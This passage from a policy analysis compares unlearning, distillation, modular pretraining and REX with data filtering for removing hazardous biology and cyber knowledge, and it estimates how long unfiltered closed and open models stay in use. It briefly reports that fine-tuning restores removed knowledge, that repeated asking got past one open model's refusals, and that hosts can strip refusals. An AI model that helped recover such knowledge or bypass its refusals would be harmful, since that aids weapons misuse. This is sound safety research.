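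A developer that used RMU on a base model and then post-trained it could therefore lose most of the benefit before release. It could apply RMU after post-training instead, but any later update might bring back the knowledge RMU had removed.

An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, helps explain this. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to those of the English-only model, on Korean text as well as English. The bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean, but when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did. Unlearning can therefore make a model respond as if it lacks some knowledge while leaving much of that knowledge in its weights.

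### Unlearning, then distilling

When Lee and colleagues trained a new model from random weights to match the same outputs, it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This method, called distillation, trains a student model to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each next token. If the teacher has unlearned a subject, the student can learn little about it from the teacher's predictions, and it doesn't start from the old weights.

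Distilling into random weights amounts to training a new model, so Lee and colleagues looked for a cheaper version. They damaged the unlearned model's weights and then repaired it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha \beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales the noise, and $\alpha$ (a different setting from the one in RMU) runs from 0 for no damage to 1 for a completely fresh start. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning, but the repair took longer. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, which could shorten preparation.

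If those percentages held for a frontier model, the repair would take 2.4 to 3.2 months instead of four, and the developer could start as soon as it had free machines. But the percentages come from experiments on models with about 100 million weights, using artificial subjects such as Korean and multiplication. On Gemma 2, a real model with 2 billion weights, the method made WMDP knowledge harder to recover, but it lowered the MMLU score by almost five points and did not clearly outperform rival methods. Lee and colleagues think they distilled for too short a time, using only 0.015 percent as much text as the original corpus contained.

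Few developers would spend more than half the cost of a pretraining run on a slightly worse version of a model they already have. The method makes more sense for developers who already plan to distil a large model into a small, cheap one, as many do. Adding an unlearning step before distillation would cost little, and the small model might then lack knowledge of a dangerous subject without the developer having to wait for the next freeze. The large model, which is usually the more dangerous of the two, would still have that knowledge.

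### Putting the knowledge where it can be removed

Another approach is to let the model learn the dangerous subject, but only in a part that the developer can later remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reserved a small share of each layer's weights for this. Documents labelled as hazardous updated only the reserved weights. For documents labelled as safe, the method temporarily set those weights to zero, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Unlabelled documents updated all the weights. After training, the method set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

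The method was tested by trying to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. Recovering the lost ability took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. It took only 13 million after RMU, a technique for removing knowledge from a model that has already been trained. The method needed about 5 percent more computation to reach the same general ability, or roughly six extra days in a four-month run.

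The method also works when some labels are missing. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the team left up to 40 percent of the Spanish stories unlabelled. The main part of the model learned only as much Spanish as it would have from 2 percent or less of those unlabelled stories. Once the reserved weights began to specialise in Spanish, they absorbed most of the unlabelled Spanish.

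*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects, with a separate module for each. One training run produced five versions of a model. Filtering would have required five runs. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering out its subject. The researchers haven't tested the method at frontier scale or checked whether the separation survives post-training, and they concede that developers may find it too complicated.

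Both methods have to be in place before pretraining starts, so they save no time on the first model that uses them, except perhaps in preparation. A developer could begin with a mediocre classifier. It could also postpone deciding how much biology knowledge a commercial model should lose, because it can choose which modules to switch on after training.

The larger time saving comes later. If a developer puts cybersecurity in its own module in 2027 and decides in 2028 that ordinary users shouldn't have it, the developer can switch the module off that day. If the worrying subject turns out not to have its own module, the developer has to wait for a freeze again.

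### Moving knowledge after pretraining

Jin and colleagues tried to get the same result with models that were already pretrained. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. In each layer, they copied the eight experts used most for hazardous text relative to ordinary text, and weakened the originals. They then continued training so that hazardous text updated only the copies, ordinary text updated only the original experts, and the router learned to separate the two kinds of text. Finally, they deleted the copies and applied a light round of RMU to the rest.

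Qwen3.5's WMDP-Bio score fell from 83.2 to 32.4 percent, where guessing would give 25. Removing the copied experts lowered the score only to 62.9, so much of the knowledge was still in the original weights and RMU had to suppress it. The model's MMLU score fell from 82.4 to 77.2. Jin and colleagues report a drop of under three points, but their baseline is the model with the copied experts, not the original Qwen3.5. Across the three models they tested, more than half of the MMLU loss in the biology experiments was in biology and health subjects.

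REX's main advantage is that it still works after the developer's own post-training. If the developer leaves the copied experts in place during fine-tuning and removes them afterwards, most new knowledge of the subject goes into those experts and is removed with them. The REX model scored 42.8 percent after training on the same 250 million tokens that brought the RMU model back to 78.3 percent.

Someone who downloads the finished model doesn't have the copied experts, though. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model after cutting them out, its score rose to 63.0 percent. By then it had recovered

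$$\frac{63.0 - 25}{83.2 - 25} \approx 0.65$$

of the original model's score above guessing, from instructions with the life-science material taken out. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, showed no change after fine-tuning on Wikipedia. REX did better on cybersecurity, where the score fell from 57.6 to 28.2 percent and rose only to 35.9 after the same fine-tuning.

This weakness matters less for a closed model, because the developer does all the fine-tuning and can keep the experts in place each time. REX might suit a company that wants to remove a subject from a model it hosts, although nobody has published a test on a frontier model.

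### Which benefits can reach an existing base model

The table uses the inputs from the worked example, with a freeze every six months, and leaves out preparation, which differs between methods.

| Method | Needed before pretraining? | Months to release, once ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the corpus | Yes | 9 | The wait |
| Good examples in the next model's midtraining | No | 5 | Mixed results in large models |
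| Good examples added to an existing base model | No | 2 | Mixed results in large models |
| Unlearning | No | 2 or less | Ordinary fine-tuning reverses most of it |
| Unlearning, then distillation | No | About 4.5 to 5 | Little evidence from realistic models |
| Removable weights or modules | Yes | 9, then almost none for later removals | Covers only subjects chosen in advance |
| REX | No | 2, plus the extra training | Fine-tuning the released model restores much of the biology |

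Most of the known benefit of alignment pretraining can reach an existing base model, so developers that believe in the method have little reason to wait for a new one. Those that doubt it can test the documents cheaply on a model they already have. The case for waiting would be stronger if someone showed, in a large model, that the effects of documents included from the start of training survive reinforcement learning better than the effects of documents added late.

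An existing model can get only some of the benefits of filtering. Within a few months, unlearning or REX can make a hosted model worse at answering dangerous questions, and a developer could use either as a stopgap while it filters the corpus for its next base model. Neither has matched filtering for models whose weights other people can fine-tune, which is where filtering is most valuable. A developer that plans to publish its weights should therefore have the filter ready before the data freeze.

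REX is recent, so this could change. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general instructions, not on the kind of biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks. Running that attack on the cut-down Qwen3.5 would require no new pretraining and would show fairly quickly how close a repaired model can come to a filtered one.

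## How long do models trained without the change stay in use?

Unfiltered models stay in use after a filtered model comes out. Developers keep selling older models for about a year, and anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep it for good. The lead time of a change to the pretraining data is therefore followed by a second delay, which lasts until the last model without the change is out of use.

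### Closed models

Developers publish shutdown dates because their customers build software on particular models. The table uses dates from OpenAI's current list, the older list in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations*. These dates apply to the API, through which other companies' software uses a model. The last column shows how long each old model stayed, or will stay, available after its successor came out.

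| Model | Release | API shutdown | Months in use | Successor | Months of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 | GPT-4o | 29 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 | 32 | GPT-5 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 | GPT-5.1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 | GPT-5.2 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 3 | Early 2024 | January 2026 | 22 | Opus 4 | 7 |
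| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 | Opus 4.5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 | Sonnet 4.6 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | October 2026 at the earliest | 16 | Gemini 3 Pro | 11 |

The six models released since the start of 2025 have lifetimes of 12 to 17 months and a median overlap of 11 months. Older OpenAI models lasted much longer. Anthropic explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it retires models because keeping them publicly available is costly and complex. Lifetimes may therefore stay short while computing power is scarce.

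A developer could shorten the overlap if it thought the old model was dangerous. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring its main models, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days, but OpenAI allows itself to move faster for safety reasons. Using that exception would be awkward if OpenAI had recently been selling the model as safe.

A model can also stay in use after its official retirement date. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to run a model after its shutdown. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host on their cloud services. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them publicly available again someday. If it had started filtering its pretraining data by then, it would have to decide whether to bring back the models trained on unfiltered data.

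A corpus can stay in use for much longer than any single product. If the last version built on a base model comes out s months after the first and stays available for ℓ months, its corpus is in use for

$$B = s + \ell$$

months. GPT-5.1, which was probably built on GPT-4o's base model, came out 18 months after GPT-4o and has a lifetime of 17 months. The corpus that OpenAI had frozen by early 2024 would then be in commercial use for 35 months, until April 2027.

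### Leaving ChatGPT is not the same as leaving the API

OpenAI usually removes a model from ChatGPT well before removing it from the API. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, three months after GPT-5.2 came out. Software developers can use it through the API for another year.

GPT-5.5 seems to have followed the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* did not list it at the end of October 2026, six months after its release. In mid-November, the API list still had no shutdown date for it. If OpenAI gives six months' notice, GPT-5.5 should stay in the API until at least May 2027, more than a year after its release.

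A model can also stay in ChatGPT after it leaves the API. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from the API in July 2025, but The Decoder reported that paying ChatGPT users would keep it until 27 June 2026.

Which date matters depends on the harm. If a model gives bad advice to people in distress, most of the exposure ends when the model leaves the consumer app. But someone who wants help with a weapon can open an API account and choose the old model by name, so for dangerous knowledge it is safer to plan around the date the model leaves the API.

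### Influence through smaller models and synthetic text

If a developer distils a small model from a large one trained on unfiltered data, the small model may pick up some of the same dangerous knowledge and remain on sale after the large one is retired. Small models often stay in use longer. Anthropic, for example, retired Claude Haiku 3 in April 2026, nine months after the larger Sonnet 3 from the same family.

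There is little documentation of how often this prolongs an old model's influence. The retirement pages list small models without naming their teachers, and a small model may have been trained on the same unfiltered corpus as its teacher anyway. The clearest public case is the synthetic text in GPT-6 Astra's training data, which isn't strictly distillation. No public test shows how much dangerous knowledge passes between models this way at frontier scale.

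### Why nobody can recall an open model

A developer can't control copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to download it, and a person who wants the dangerous knowledge will keep the old files. Deleting the original download page doesn't help once others have posted copies.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what a developer permanently gives up by releasing a model's weights: monitoring, control over access, and the ability to improve safeguards or withdraw the model. This permanence also benefits honest users, because no supplier can change or retire a model they depend on.

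The safeguards trained into these models are also weak. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models tested. CAISI scored whether the answers were compliant and detailed, not whether they were correct, so the result doesn't measure GLM-5.2's knowledge of dangerous biology. Anyone who hosts the model can remove its refusals, and then only gaps in that knowledge would limit its answers.

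### How far behind are open models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month estimate may be a little low.

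Newer figures are somewhat longer but narrower. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity. AISI found four to seven months in the same field, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

Public benchmarks can make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that could not have been in GLM-5.2's training data.

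Four to seven months is a reasonable range for general ability. None of these studies measured the gap in weapons-related biology, where it could be larger or smaller. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### A filtered model in March 2028

In the earlier example, a developer decides on a new filter in December 2026 and releases its first model trained on filtered data in March 2028. Here we also assume that its previous base model came out in September 2027 and follows the typical retirement pattern, and that no developer of open models applies such a filter.

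| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2027 | The developer releases its last unfiltered base model as a product |
| January to April 2028 | Open models match that product |
| March 2028 | The filtered model comes out |
| June 2028 | The unfiltered predecessor leaves the consumer app, if it follows GPT-5.1 |
| July to October 2028 | An unfiltered open model matches the filtered one in general ability |
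| February 2029 | The predecessor leaves the API, after an 11-month overlap |
| No date | The open models remain available |

The developer releases its first filtered model 15 months after the decision and stops serving unfiltered models on its own API at 26 months. Recent overlaps between a model and its successor have ranged from 8 to 16 months, which would put the predecessor's removal between November 2028 and July 2029.

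Withdrawing the predecessor sooner would do little to prevent misuse. By the time the filtered model comes out, open models are about as capable as the predecessor, and they run without its classifiers and account checks. An attacker with the skill to host an open model would have little reason to use the closed predecessor.

Filtering the new model gives more protection, because the most capable system an attacker can reach then lacks the dangerous knowledge. This protection lasts four to seven months, until an open model catches up. If the developer also filters every later generation, attackers stay about that far behind each time.

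AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. A gap of a few months seems less useful in biology, where a new vaccine or better screening of DNA orders would probably take longer.

The money and skill needed to run a large open model provide some further protection in practice, but the cost is falling. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. If that holds, a model as capable as the filtered one could run on a home computer by March 2029.

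### Coverage matters more for misuse

An attacker can choose among all the available models. If $h_i$ is the useful help an attacker can get from model i, the help available is roughly

$$H = \max_i h_i$$

Suppose three equally capable models would each give an attacker help worth 10 on some scale, and one developer's filter reduces its model's score to 2. The attacker uses one of the other two and still gets 10. Filtering reduces the help available to the attacker only when the other developers filter too, or when the filtered model had been more capable than the others.

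For the same reason, filtering by the leading open developer alone would not be enough. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, open models from two Chinese companies, came out two weeks apart in early 2026, and their scores on Epoch's index differ by less than two points. If only one company had filtered its corpus, attackers could have used the other's model with almost no loss in general ability. All the leading open developers would have to filter, and even that would only prevent the next open models from being more useful to attackers than the ones people already have.

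Current policy does little to bring this about. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but apparently doesn't cover open ones so far.

Using the maximum overstates the problem somewhat, because not all attackers know which model is best or how to run it. A filter in the most popular assistant could still stop a careless or unskilled person who would never download an open model.

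Alignment works differently because the danger comes from what a model does of its own accord. If $r_i$ is a small probability that model i causes a disaster this way, the total risk is roughly

$$R \approx \sum_i r_i$$

If, for illustration, three models each pose a 3 percent risk, the total is about 9 percent. If one developer reduces its model's risk to 1 percent, the total falls to about 7 percent, even if the other two don't change. In practice, the risks won't be equal. A developer's most capable model probably poses more risk than its older ones, especially if the developer uses it for internal AI research. Improving that model is therefore valuable even if a weaker open model with bad tendencies stays available forever.

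Old versions matter less here too. A developer can move its own staff and research agents to the better-aligned model on the first day, without waiting for customers to leave the API, so the first developer to adopt a measure that works reduces risk straight away. Wider adoption would still help, because a developer can't protect itself from a rival's misaligned model.
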